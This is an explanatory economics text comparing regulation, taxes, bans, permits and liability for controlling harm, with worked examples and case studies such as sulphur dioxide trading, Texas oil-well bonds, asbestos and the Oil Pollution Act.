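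The gains from trading itself turned out smaller than the models had suggested. In 1995 and 1996 the utilities spent about $300 million a year more than the cheapest solution would have required. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) used the actual behavior of 761 generating units in 2002 to estimate that trading saved about $200 million that year compared with a uniform standard. They call this a lower bound, partly because emissions from those units were still well above the long-run target.

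Permits were also uniform, in that one permit covered one ton anywhere in the country, though a ton does more damage where more people breathe it. Plants in the thinly populated West tended to sell permits to plants in the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues found that, as a result, health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if every plant had kept to its own allocation. So the suggestion that a single tax rate suits air pollution, because a ton does similar damage whoever emits it, is only roughly right for sulphur dioxide.

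Monitors recorded emissions continuously, and a plant had to pay $2,000 for each ton it emitted without a permit. A permit cost about $100 in 1997. With detection almost certain and a penalty about twenty times the price of a permit, close to 100 per cent of plants complied.

The choice of instrument also mattered much less than the decision to act. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that the programme's benefits, almost all to human health, were worth $59–116 billion a year. Compulsory scrubbers, at $2.6 billion, would have cost more than permits, but their benefits would still have far exceeded their cost.

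### When a ban is right

A ban works like a tax so high that nobody would choose to pay it. It is therefore right only when no realistic tax on the activity would be too high. Faure and colleagues' version of this condition is that an activity is undesirable if its costs to society exceed its benefits even when people take the best precautions.

Firm A's jobs illustrate the test. Each job costs society at least 11 in care and expected harm, so forbidding the jobs worth 8 and 4 loses nothing. Forbidding every job would also stop those worth 20 and 14, losing a net value of 12. A ban does avoid one problem with safety standards, because an inspector only has to check whether the activity is taking place, not how carefully it is done.

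A ban costs much less when the banned activity has a close substitute, because the only value lost is what the activity adds over the next best alternative. If customers could get a result worth 18 from a harmless method at the same price, Firm A's most valuable job would add only 2 while still costing society 11, and a ban on all its jobs would be justified.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for a different kind of ban, one that lasts until people know more. Imagine an activity worth 10 a year for 20 years, with a one-in-ten chance of permanently destroying something worth 1,000 as soon as it starts. Allowing it at once is worth 100 on average, which is the 200 in benefits minus an expected loss of 100. If a year of research could settle whether the danger is real, banning the activity for that year would be better. Society would lose the first year's benefit but have a nine-in-ten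 chance of 19 safe years, worth 171 on average. Even if the research took eight years, waiting would be worth 108. If the harm were reversible, society could instead start at once and stop at the first sign of harm.

The argument for waiting depends on the research producing an answer. Some dangers are hard to study without any experience of the activity, and if the research fails, the only result of the wait is years of lost benefits.

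White phosphorus matches were close to an ideal case for a ban. The phosphorus gave match workers phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed the jawbone, and a safer compound, phosphorus sesquisulfide, also made good matches. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the safer match but gave it up in January 1911 at President Taft's request, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). If the company had kept the patent, a ban on white phosphorus matches could have given it control of the market.

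Many European countries had already banned white phosphorus matches. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) finds that nearly all the interested parties in the United States wanted a ban too, but no state wanted to act first. The first state to ban the matches would have put its own factories at a disadvantage without keeping the matches off the national market.

It was unclear whether Congress could forbid manufacturing within a state, but it could levy taxes. *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) imposed a tax of two cents per hundred matches, or $2.88 on a case of 14,400. It also banned imports from 1913 and exports from 1914, and gave manufacturers until 1915 to sell their matches untaxed. After that, selling matches without tax stamps could bring a fine of up to $1,000 and two years in prison. Congress set the tax high enough to end production, and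 succeeded, whereas a corrective tax would have equaled the expected harm from making each match.

The victims worked for the match companies and could in theory have demanded higher wages for the risk, so the harm was not a pure externality. The case is still good evidence that a ban costs little when the harm is severe, every producer has access to a substitute, and the law covers the whole market, though few products meet all three conditions.

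### Lobbying and capture

Regulators sometimes serve the industry they regulate, or another organised group, instead of the public. Economists call this capture. Mancur Olson's explanation, as Faure and colleagues summarise it, is that a few large firms can organise easily and each has a lot at stake, while the people at risk are numerous and scattered, and some don't know they are at risk. The usual result is a rule that is late, too lenient or poorly enforced.

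The scrubber rule shows that capture can also produce rules that are strict and wasteful. If utilities could meet a limit by burning cleaner western coal, eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal would lose customers. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how those mining interests and environmental groups both helped bring about full scrubbing instead of a cheaper alternative. The two lobbies had different aims but supported the same expensive device, and electricity customers paid for it. They did not compete in the way that Becker argued can push regulation closer to the public interest.

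Such favours continued under permits. Congress gave 3.5 million extra permits to firms that installed scrubbers, to protect jobs in high-sulphur coal regions. Some state regulators also made it easier for utilities to recover the cost of scrubbers than of other methods.

Faure and colleagues list several remedies. Governments can divide rule-making among different authorities, allow appeals against new rules, and give outsiders the right to demand an inspection. These remedies have drawbacks and don't always work.

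Relying on liability would shift some of this pressure from regulators to the courts. Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite an argument by earlier economists that liability is more open to persuasion and bribery, because the sums at stake after an accident are larger. If inspectors visited Firm B every year, a fine of just over 13 would make it take proper care, so it would gain little by bribing an inspector. After an accident, it would gain up to 196 by swaying a judge. The difference shrinks if inspections are rare, because the fine then has to be larger.

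A captured agency can change the rules for a whole industry, while a corrupt verdict normally settles only one case. But judges can also protect a whole industry, even without bribery. English courts did this by excusing railways from paying for most of the fires they caused.

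## Why liability can charge too little

An industry can escape much of the cost of its accidents even if the courts do it no favours. Some victims never sue, and some injurers have too little money to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds both possibilities to the accident model. An accident does harm of h, but the firm expects to pay only

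chance of being sued × the smaller of h and the firm's assets.

A firm decides how much to spend on care based on what it expects to pay for an accident. Firm B's accidents do harm of 196, so the best amount for it to spend on care is 13, but it spends less whenever it expects to pay less than 196.

| Firm B's position | Expected payment per accident | Care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
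| Always sued, can pay in full | 196 | 13 | **27** |
| Victims sue only half the time | 98 | 8.9 | 28.7 |
| Owns 49 | 49 | 6 | 34 |
| Owns 25 | 25 | 4 | 43.2 |
| Owns 25, victims sue half the time | 12.5 | 2.5 | 58 |

Like moderate errors in damages, halving the expected payment adds little to total cost, but losses grow quickly as the payment shrinks further.

### Firms that cannot pay

Many ordinary businesses are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. A small manufacturer's product, for example, could kill many people. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so when damages exceed a company's assets, the victims bear the rest. A Texas bankruptcy lawyer says in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) that money cannot be recovered once it is gone.

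If Firm B owns only 25, an accident can cost it no more than 25. It therefore spends 4 on care instead of 13, which raises the total cost from 27 to 43.2. A more harmful accident would not change this spending. If the harm were 19,600, the best amount to spend on care would be 139, but Firm B would still spend 4.

Firm B would also take on too much work. Its own expected cost is 9 a year (4 for care and 5 for damages), so it would accept work worth 10, and society would lose 33.2.

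Negligence works better than strict liability here, at least for inducing care. If the courts require care of 13, Firm B can spend 13 and owe nothing. A firm with assets of 60 would face an expected cost of at least 14.5 if it ignored the standard, so it complies. In this example, Firm B meets the standard as long as its assets exceed 49, a quarter of the harm. With assets of only 25, it would choose to be negligent, because its expected cost would be 9 instead of 13.

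### Making sure the money is there

The simplest fix is to bar firms whose assets fall below a minimum. Shavell calls this a blunt instrument, because some poorly funded firms do more good than harm. If Firm B had assets of 25 and its work were worth 100, society would gain 56.8 from letting it operate, even with its low level of care, but a minimum of 196 would bar it.

A bond is more flexible. The firm deposits money, or pays a surety company to guarantee it, and the money is available for victims or cleanup if the firm defaults. A bond of 196 would make Firm B's owners or its surety responsible for the whole harm. But a cash deposit ties up capital. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, a deposit of 196 costs 19.6 a year, more than the firm should spend on care. A surety's fee must cover vetting the firm as well as expected losses, and that extra cost can force some firms worth keeping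 to close.

Compulsory insurance avoids the large deposit. It has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy cover. Firm B's expected cost without insurance is 9 a year. With full cover at a fair premium, its lowest possible cost would be 27, made up of 13 for care and 14 for the premium. Most of the extra 18 would protect other people. Shavell gives a similar example of a person who owns $10,000 and considers insuring against a liability of $100,000. Of that cover, $90,000 is for losses the person would never bear.

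Whether an insurance mandate restores the price depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can check Firm B's care, it can charge a premium of 39.2 when the firm spends 4 on care and 14 when it spends 13. The firm then spends 13, as it would under strict liability if it had ample assets, and takes on only work worth more than its total cost of 27.

If the insurer can't observe care, the premium is the same however careful the firm is. With full cover, Firm B would spend nothing on care, and an accident would be certain. The total cost would be 196, compared with 43.2 without insurance. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this weakening of the incentive to take care.

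Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the firm. If Firm B had to pay the first 25 of any claim, it would again spend 4 on care. The fair premium for the remaining 171 would be 34.2, which brings the firm's expected cost to 43.2. The firm would still take too little care, but it would turn down any work worth less than its cost to society.

Shavell notes that forbidding liability insurance can sometimes work better than requiring it when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes. If insurance is forbidden, a firm that could pay 196 itself but would otherwise have insured has its own money at stake. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, and some American jurisdictions still prohibit insurance against punitive damages.

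Insurers' record as private safety inspectors is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes insurers that audited their clients, enforced safety codes and funded safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers put less pressure on firms to prevent them. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favours a narrow insurance mandate for frontier AI developers.

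Mandatory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it. Many American insurers began offering pollution policies in the early 1980s, but the market collapsed in 1984 after London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, withdrew from it.

Courts could instead make a firm's parent company or lenders pay what the firm cannot. If Firm B's parent owed the missing 171, it would have reason to insist on care of 13. It might require training for people who transport hazardous waste, buy a safer tanker truck, or refuse to finance the work. Company law usually protects parents from their subsidiaries' debts, so making them liable would be a substantial change.

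Extending liability to those who deal with a risky firm adds defendants and legal costs, and each of them has to investigate the firm. A lender that is liable but cannot supervise its borrower may charge more for the loan. As Rohan Pitchford pointed out in 1995, that leaves the borrower with fewer assets and even less reason to be careful.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Oil and gas wells suit bonds because the owner's final bill is predictable. At the end of a well's life, someone has to plug it to stop methane leaks and groundwater pollution. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Many producers are very small, and Boomhower's online appendix to a study of Texas shows that two-fifths of the state's producers had annual revenue below about $86,000, in 2010 dollars.

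In 2001 Texas passed a law extending bond requirements to all producers. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the regulator had assigned the renewal months. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses this phase-in to compare the output of firms that already had to hold bonds with that of firms that did not yet have to.

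The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of roughly 10 per cent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent left, up from 17 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7 per cent left in both years. Output at the smaller four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 per cent when the requirement reached them. Boomhower found no measurable effect of licence renewal in the surrounding years.

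Much of the lost production moved to other firms. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 12.8 per cent of the high-quality leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9 per cent in adjacent years. Boomhower concludes that most production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The output that disappeared was expensive to produce and, like the branch railway line, may have done more harm than good.

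Environmental results improved sharply.

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | −65% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells), per active drilling rig | −69% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | about −23% |

The number of orphan wells (wells with no solvent owner to plug them) left behind by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

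The evidence on output is stronger than the evidence on the environment, which comes mainly from comparing Texas before and after the law. Boomhower also checked the environmental results against Louisiana, which had no such change, and the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller but still large, at 51 per cent. He reviewed the other Texas rule changes of 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving, so the figures don't measure how much individual firms improved.

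A bond works only if it is large enough. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), an advocacy group, cites a federal finding that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019, against an average cleanup cost of $71,000. The government had set the minimum bonds in 1951 and 1960. It later raised them, but a proposed rule would return the minimums for single leases and statewide operations to their old levels.

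Texas's own rule did not end the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the state still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones.

Firms can also avoid plugging costs by selling their old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023 and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026) found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than idle wells that had not.

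A small firm may have a legitimate reason to buy an old well, since its lower running costs can keep the well profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But an efficient buyer would still have to plug the well eventually. Armitage said on a Resources for the Future podcast that requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life would help ensure that it gets plugged. The first owner would then have to fund the cleanup while the well was still earning money.

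### Lawsuits that never come

A firm with plenty of money also takes too little care if victims often fail to sue. They may not know who hurt them, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover. The standard remedy is to divide damages by the chance of being sued, as in the formula for fines. If victims sue Firm B half the time, a court should award 392, which leads the firm to spend 13 on care. Shavell would therefore impose extra damages on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one whose harm is easy to notice.

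The court has to estimate how many victims don't sue, and if its estimate is too high, firms take too much care. Larger awards also attract more lawsuits, so the court should use a smaller multiplier. The multiplier has no effect on a firm with assets of 25, because the firm can't pay even the basic award.

Harm spread thinly across many people may produce no lawsuits. If one unit in the model is $1,000, an accident at Firm B does $196,000 of damage. Divided among 10,000 households, that is $19.60 each. No household will hire a lawyer to recover that amount, so there is no award for a court to multiply. A class action can combine the claims, but for continuing pollution that affects millions of people, measuring each person's loss could cost more than a tax or a rule would.

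Victims may also lose in court because they cannot prove what caused their illness. Suppose Firm B's emissions could cause an outbreak of a disease, and other sources also cause one in one year out of five. By spending 4, the firm can reduce its own risk to one in five. It is then no more likely than the other sources to have caused an outbreak, so under the usual standard of proof it owes nothing and has no reason to spend more.

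Proportional liability would correct this. If Firm B spent 13, its own risk would be one in 14, and the court would attribute about 26 per cent of each outbreak to it. It would pay about 52 in roughly 27 per cent of years, or 14 a year on average, equal to the harm it causes. But if the court uses market share instead of each firm's actual risk, the maker of a safer drug pays at the same rate as its competitors.

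Another remedy is to shift the burden of proof, so that Firm B pays for every outbreak unless it can show that something else caused it. If it can never show this, it still spends 13 on care, because its care has no effect on the other sources. But it also pays an average of 39.2 a year for outbreaks it did not cause. It would close unless its work were worth at least 66.2, although that work costs society only 27. The remedy works better where other causes are rare or where the firm holds the evidence needed to identify them.

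### Asbestos and long delays

Delay combines these problems, because evidence disappears and companies fail before the illness appears. A company with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 21 per cent chance of surviving 30 years. If Firm B's victims fell ill 30 years after exposure, the firm would expect to pay about 42 instead of 196, and it would spend 5.5 on care. The managers who made that choice would probably have retired before anyone sued.

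Asbestos, a mineral fibre once common in insulation, causes cancers and lung diseases that often appear 20 to 50 years after a worker inhales the dust. American shipyards used asbestos heavily during the Second World War. In 1973, a federal appeals court first clearly established that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn insulation workers. By then many of the people who would later sue had already inhaled the dust, and no award could change the precautions taken in the 1940s.

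Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still solvent, but it expected far more lawsuits than it could pay for. A trust took over the claims in 1988 but soon ran short of money, and in 1995 it cut payments to 10 per cent of each claim's value. As other producers also went bankrupt, plaintiffs turned to solvent companies that had been less involved with asbestos.

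Courts and legislatures can start the time limit for suing when a victim discovers the disease rather than at exposure, but the defendant may be insolvent by then. Insurance bought at the time of exposure may still pay after the company has gone out of business, though it encourages care only if the insurer foresaw the danger and charged for it. Asbestos claims on policies sold decades earlier contributed to the losses that nearly ruined the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s.

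A large company that foresees the claims can use the delay to move dangerous work elsewhere. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that firms hand hazardous tasks to small, separate companies to keep their own assets out of claimants' reach. They tested this by comparing changes in liability law in the early 1970s with the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They link the legal changes to substantial changes in entry and suggest that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem. The pattern fits their theory, but the entry data don't show why the new companies were created.

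*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study, gives only partial support. It compared accidental pollution releases across American states as they adopted different liability laws for hazardous waste. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted it. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

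### Harm too large for any court

A large enough disaster could destroy the company responsible, its insurers and the courts that would have awarded damages. The company would then pay nothing for the worst outcome, however rich it had been. Raising damages or making parent companies liable would not help, because nobody would be left to collect the money. The threat of prison can influence people who have no assets to lose, but it also requires a working court.

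Insurance helps only up to the insurer's capital. An insurer with 1,000 can lose no more than 1,000 on an accident that causes 19,600 in harm, so it too has reason to underprice the risk. Some legal scholars have proposed that AI developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

A corrective tax could still charge for the danger in advance. If the accident had a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the tax would be 19.6. But an official who estimated the chance at one in 10,000 would charge only 1.96, and years without an accident would provide little evidence of which estimate was right.

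## Choosing between rules and liability, and using both

Liability fails when injurers cannot pay or victims do not sue, and rules fail when officials know too little about the firms they regulate. The choice between them therefore depends on the activity. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) reduced the choice to four factors, which economists still use as a starting point.

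| Factor | Favours liability when | Favours rules when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The people creating the risk know more than officials | Officials know more |
| Ability to pay | Injurers can pay for the worst likely harm | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can easily tell who harmed them and have enough at stake to sue | Harm is scattered, delayed or hard to trace |
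| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Accidents and lawsuits are common, and checks are cheap |

All four factors favour liability when a man cuts down a tree in his garden. He knows far more than any agency about whether it might hit his neighbour's garage, he can probably pay for the garage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue. Liability is less suited to carrying explosives through a tunnel, because everyone knows it is dangerous and an explosion could cost more than the carrier owns. Shavell suggests that the law already roughly follows this pattern, though he adds that interest groups also influence which activities governments regulate.

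The list does not assign weights to the factors, which matters when they conflict. Faure and colleagues apply it to legal but unhealthy products and find that the first three factors favour rules and only administrative cost favours liability. They conclude that government should rely mainly on rules but keep liability in reserve, partly because industry lobbying can weaken the rules.

### The cost of checking

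Inspectors have to visit firms whether or not anything goes wrong, but a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, calculates how much this difference saves in enforcement costs, using fire sprinklers in restaurants as an example.

Without sprinklers, a restaurant has a 4 per cent risk of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk to 1 per cent. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500, whether an inspector or a court does it.

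Inspecting all restaurants costs $500 each. Under negligence, an owner without sprinklers would expect to pay $4,000 in damages, so the owner installs them. Courts then have to check only the 1 per cent of restaurants that have a fire, which costs an average of $5 across all restaurants.

Random inspections narrow the cost gap, but negligence still costs less. If the fine for having no sprinklers were also $100,000, inspecting 2 per cent of restaurants would be enough to make owners comply, at an average cost of $10. The difference remains because under negligence an owner who skips the sprinklers becomes four times as likely to be examined, while random inspections are no more likely to reach dangerous restaurants.

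This result depends on generous assumptions about courts. If it cost a court $5,000 to establish the facts, negligence would cost $50 per restaurant, five times as much as random inspections. But few regulators can impose a $100,000 fine for a missing device. If the maximum fine were $16,550, the federal limit for a serious workplace safety violation, inspectors would have to visit about 12 per cent of restaurants, at an average cost of $60 per restaurant.

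The advantage also disappears if the owner is judgment-proof. The owner of a restaurant worth $10,000 would expect to pay only $400 in damages without sprinklers, but a $10,000 fine would be enough to make the owner install them if inspectors visited at least one restaurant in five.

Courts look at conduct in more detail than regulators do, partly because checking after an accident costs little. A fire code can require sprinklers and exit signs, but it can't list every hazard. If paper decorations catch fire because somebody hung them too close to a halogen lamp, a court can decide whether that was careless even if the code never mentions halogen lamps.

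### Fixed prices and fixed limits

Shavell's factors concern rules and liability. A related debate, about limits and taxes, began in 1974, when Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* whether officials who don't know what it costs a firm to reduce pollution should set a limit or a price. With full information, officials could reach the same result either way. If they are unsure of the cost, a limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost uncertain, and a price does the reverse.

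Weitzman's rule compares two slopes. Marginal cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne of pollution, and it rises as the firm runs out of easy cuts. Marginal benefit is the harm prevented by cutting one more tonne, and it usually falls as the air or water becomes cleaner. A price does better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a limit does better if marginal benefit is steeper. For straight lines, the average advantage of a price is

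σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where c is the slope of marginal cost, b is the steepness of marginal benefit, and σ² is the variance of marginal cost, a measure of how unsure officials are about it. A negative result means that a limit is better.

Suppose cutting the q-th tonne of pollution costs a factory 4 + 2q if its costs are low and 16 + 2q if they are high. The two cases are equally likely, and only the factory will know which is true. Beside a hardy river, the q-th tonne cut prevents harm of 40 − q. Beside a fragile river, it prevents harm of 70 − 4q. In both places, officials who know only the average cost would order a cut of 10 tonnes or set a tax of 30 per tonne.

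| | Hardy river | Fragile river |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut if costs are low / high | 12 / 8 | 11 / 9 |
| Cut under the limit | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Cut under the tax of 30 | 13 / 7 | 13 / 7 |
| Average loss under the limit | 6 | **3** |
| Average loss under the tax | **1.5** | 12 |

The losses are measured against the best cut for the factory's true costs. Here σ² is 36 and c is 2, so the formula gives the tax an advantage of 4.5 on the hardy river and a disadvantage of 9 on the fragile one, matching the table. The tax produces the same cuts on both rivers, but missing the best cut by 2 tonnes does much more damage where harm changes quickly.

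Limits are therefore most useful near a threshold, such as the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. Weitzman also gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a set price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but it might attract too few. With climate change, by contrast, the damage depends on the total stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that five or ten years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to that stock. The marginal benefit of cuts over such a period is almost flat, which favours a tax.

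Officials' uncertainty about the harm affects both instruments equally unless harm and cost tend to rise together, so it does not appear in the formula. When many firms have independent costs, prices gain an advantage because a single price leads firms with lower costs to cut pollution more and firms with higher costs to cut it less.

### A charge that follows the harm

The tax of 30 does badly on the fragile river because it stays at 30 however much harm the factory does. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that most of the case for limits depends on restricting the tax to a fixed rate. If the factory instead paid for all the harm it did, each tonne it cut would save it 40 − q on one river and 70 − 4q on the other. It would make the best cut in all four cases, so the average loss would be zero.

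Such a charge also requires less information than either a limit or a fixed tax. Officials need to know how harm varies with pollution, but they don't have to estimate the factory's costs. If the harm is uncertain, they can charge for the expected harm. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a limit is itself a variable charge, set at zero up to the limit and prohibitively high above it. That schedule would be the best one available only by coincidence.

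Weitzman had anticipated part of this objection, admitting that there is no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price and a single quantity. He chose them because they are simple and familiar, and because a full schedule would be costly to draw up and could be out of date by the time it was finished. Kaplow and Shavell answer that a schedule need not be harder to use than an income tax table.

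Kaplow and Shavell's reply is strongest for a single polluter. When many factories share a river, the harm from one factory's last tonne depends on what the others discharge, so no factory knows its charge in advance. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that firms would learn to predict the charge, or that officials could adjust a simple tax until it matched the harm. They rely partly on informal judgement for this, and they leave out administrative costs and politics.

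Strict liability is a charge of this kind, and nobody has to draw up the schedule beforehand. But the charge matches the harm only when injurers pay damages in full. For a judgment-proof firm, the charge stops rising once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, which is where a steep charge would be most useful. So a threshold beyond which harm becomes enormous is still a good reason for a limit, unless the firm has the money or insurance to pay for the harm it would cause by crossing it.

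### Three firms under both instruments

Most dangerous industries include some firms that can pay for the harm they cause and some that cannot. In the accident model, an accident at Firm A does harm of 36 and one at Firm B does harm of 196, and both firms can pay in full. Suppose they have a competitor, Firm C, whose accidents also do harm of 196 but whose assets are only 25. As before, a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x).

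| | Care: A, B, C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 5, 13, 4 | 81.2 |
| Best single rule alone | 10.9, 10.9, 10.9 | 68.7 |
| Liability and a rule | 9.8, 13, 9.8 | **68.1** |
| Ideal | 5, 13, 13 | 65 |

Under liability alone, A and B take the right amount of care, but C takes so little that it adds 16.2 to the total. A single rule corrects most of C's error, but it makes A spend about twice as much as it should and lets B spend too little. When both are used, the rule sets a minimum and liability gives B a reason to exceed it.

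The best standard is lower when liability is also used. A standard used alone has to cover all three firms, whose average harm is about 143, and the best one is 10.9. When liability controls B, the standard matters only for A and C. Their average harm is 116, so the best standard falls to 9.8, and A wastes less money.

The combination saves only 0.6 compared with the rule alone, which is hardly enough to justify a court system. It saves much more if firms differ more. If an accident at Firm B did harm of 900, the total would be 113.2 under liability alone, 113.6 under the best single rule and 100.1 under both, compared with an ideal of 97. A low standard would then suit the other two firms, and liability would lead Firm B to spend 29.

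These totals also leave out the activity level. Under the rule alone, Firm B spends 10.9 and pays nothing for accidents, so it would accept work worth 12 even though the work costs society 27.4. With liability added, it has to cover its full cost of 27, so it turns the work down. Firm C would still take on too much work.

Shavell proved the general result in 1983. Using both instruments is best when liability is somewhat weakened but still leads some firms to exceed the standard. If liability is too weak for that, it does not increase care, and if every firm always pays in full, the standard is unnecessary. In his example, firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard on its own requires $86.12 of care. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard to use with liability falls to $70, and most firms take more care than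 it requires. If each has $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, the best standard stays at $86.12 and no firm exceeds it.

A rule is also useful when officials know about a danger that firms underestimate. Shavell extends the example so that each firm knows its own circumstances, but only officials know the size of a further component of the harm. Firms expect this component to be $10,000. If it is $10,000, the best standard to use alongside liability is again $70. If it is $20,000, the best standard rises to $81. If it is zero, no standard is needed because firms are already more careful than the true risk requires.

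### Should obeying the rule be a defence?

A firm that has met every official requirement may argue that this should protect it from lawsuits, which lawyers call the regulatory-compliance defence. American courts generally reject this defence in negligence cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Breaking a safety statute, by contrast, usually counts as negligence.

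In the three-firm example, the defence would remove Firm B's reason to exceed the standard. Firm B would cut its care from 13 to 9.8, and the total would rise from 68.1 to about 69. If Firm B's accidents did harm of 900, the defence would raise the firm's cost to society from 59 to 93. Officials could respond by setting a higher standard, but they would again be relying on a rule alone, with all the waste that causes at Firm A.

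Supporters of the defence argue that if a regulator did not require a precaution, it must have decided the precaution was not worth taking. Shavell thinks this misunderstands why regulators leave precautions out. A fire code might have no rule about oily rags in storage closets because inspecting every closet in the city would cost too much, not because anyone decided that leaving them there was safe.

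That answer is less convincing when the regulator did consider the precaution. If an agency has tested two designs and approved one, a jury that later prefers the other may know less than the agency did. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model of mistaken verdicts supports some protection in such cases. A narrow defence could protect the firm only for choices that a competent regulator examined with full information from the firm. It would still be risky if the industry had captured the regulator, because a lenient standard would then also protect firms from liability.

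Allowing the defence of having obeyed a rule would turn strict liability into something close to negligence, and the firm would again have no reason to limit its activity.

### The Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which combined a design mandate with strict liability and required proof of ability to pay.

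The mandate requires tankers to have double hulls, so that the inner hull can hold the oil if something pierces the outer one. Congress phased in the requirement by ships' age and size. Large single-hulled ships began to lose access to American waters in 1995, and some could keep using offshore ports and unloading areas until 2015.

The Act also makes whoever is responsible for a ship strictly liable for cleanup costs and damages, up to a cap. *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) reports that owners needed insurance of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater, and faced unlimited liability for gross negligence. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* noted that the Act left state laws in place, most of which imposed unlimited liability for cleanup.

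The two parts address different causes of harm. *Double Hull Tanker Review*, from PWSRCAC, a citizens' council for Prince William Sound, points out that a double hull makes a spill smaller or less likely once an accident has happened, but does not prevent the accident. Human error causes most tanker accidents, and an inspector in port cannot see how tired the crew will be next week. Liability gives the owner a reason to guard against crew fatigue too.

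Homan and Steiner, who had both worked for the US Coast Guard, studied spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004. They allowed for changes in the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers and the price of oil. They found that spills of more than 10,000 gallons were about 63 per cent less frequent after the Act, not counting any effect of double hulls. They estimated that without the Act there would have been 26 such spills in 2004 instead of five.

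Double hulls appeared to reduce spills further, but this result was less certain. For the larger spills, it was statistically significant in yearly data but not in quarterly data. The researchers also lacked full records for ships visiting the United States, so they had to use the share of double hulls in the world fleet.

The timing gives some support to the idea that liability mattered. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that tankers and barges had no spill of more than a million gallons in American waters from 1991 to 1995. Coast Guard records going back to 1973 showed no similar period. The mandate cannot explain this early improvement, because it had not yet forced many ships to change their hulls. People in the industry told the council's committee that owners had become more aware of their potential liability, but the committee could not confirm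 from the available data that the ships had improved.

Neither study isolates the effect of liability. The 63 per cent figure also reflects better inspections, spill planning and anything else that changed around 1991, and there was no comparison group of similar waters without the Act. Spills had already been falling before 1990. The estimate of 26 spills is especially uncertain because it projects a model based on 15 years of data another 14 years ahead. The evidence that the package reduced spills is reasonably good, but the evidence on how much each part contributed is much weaker.

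The council was more confident about the eventual effect of double hulls. Using engineering calculations from ship designs rather than measurements, it projected that replacing the whole single-hulled fleet would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and cut the volume of oil from such accidents by two-thirds. Liability alone might not have been enough to achieve this, because owners could keep a ship for decades and a cap on damages weakened their reason to pay for a safer replacement.

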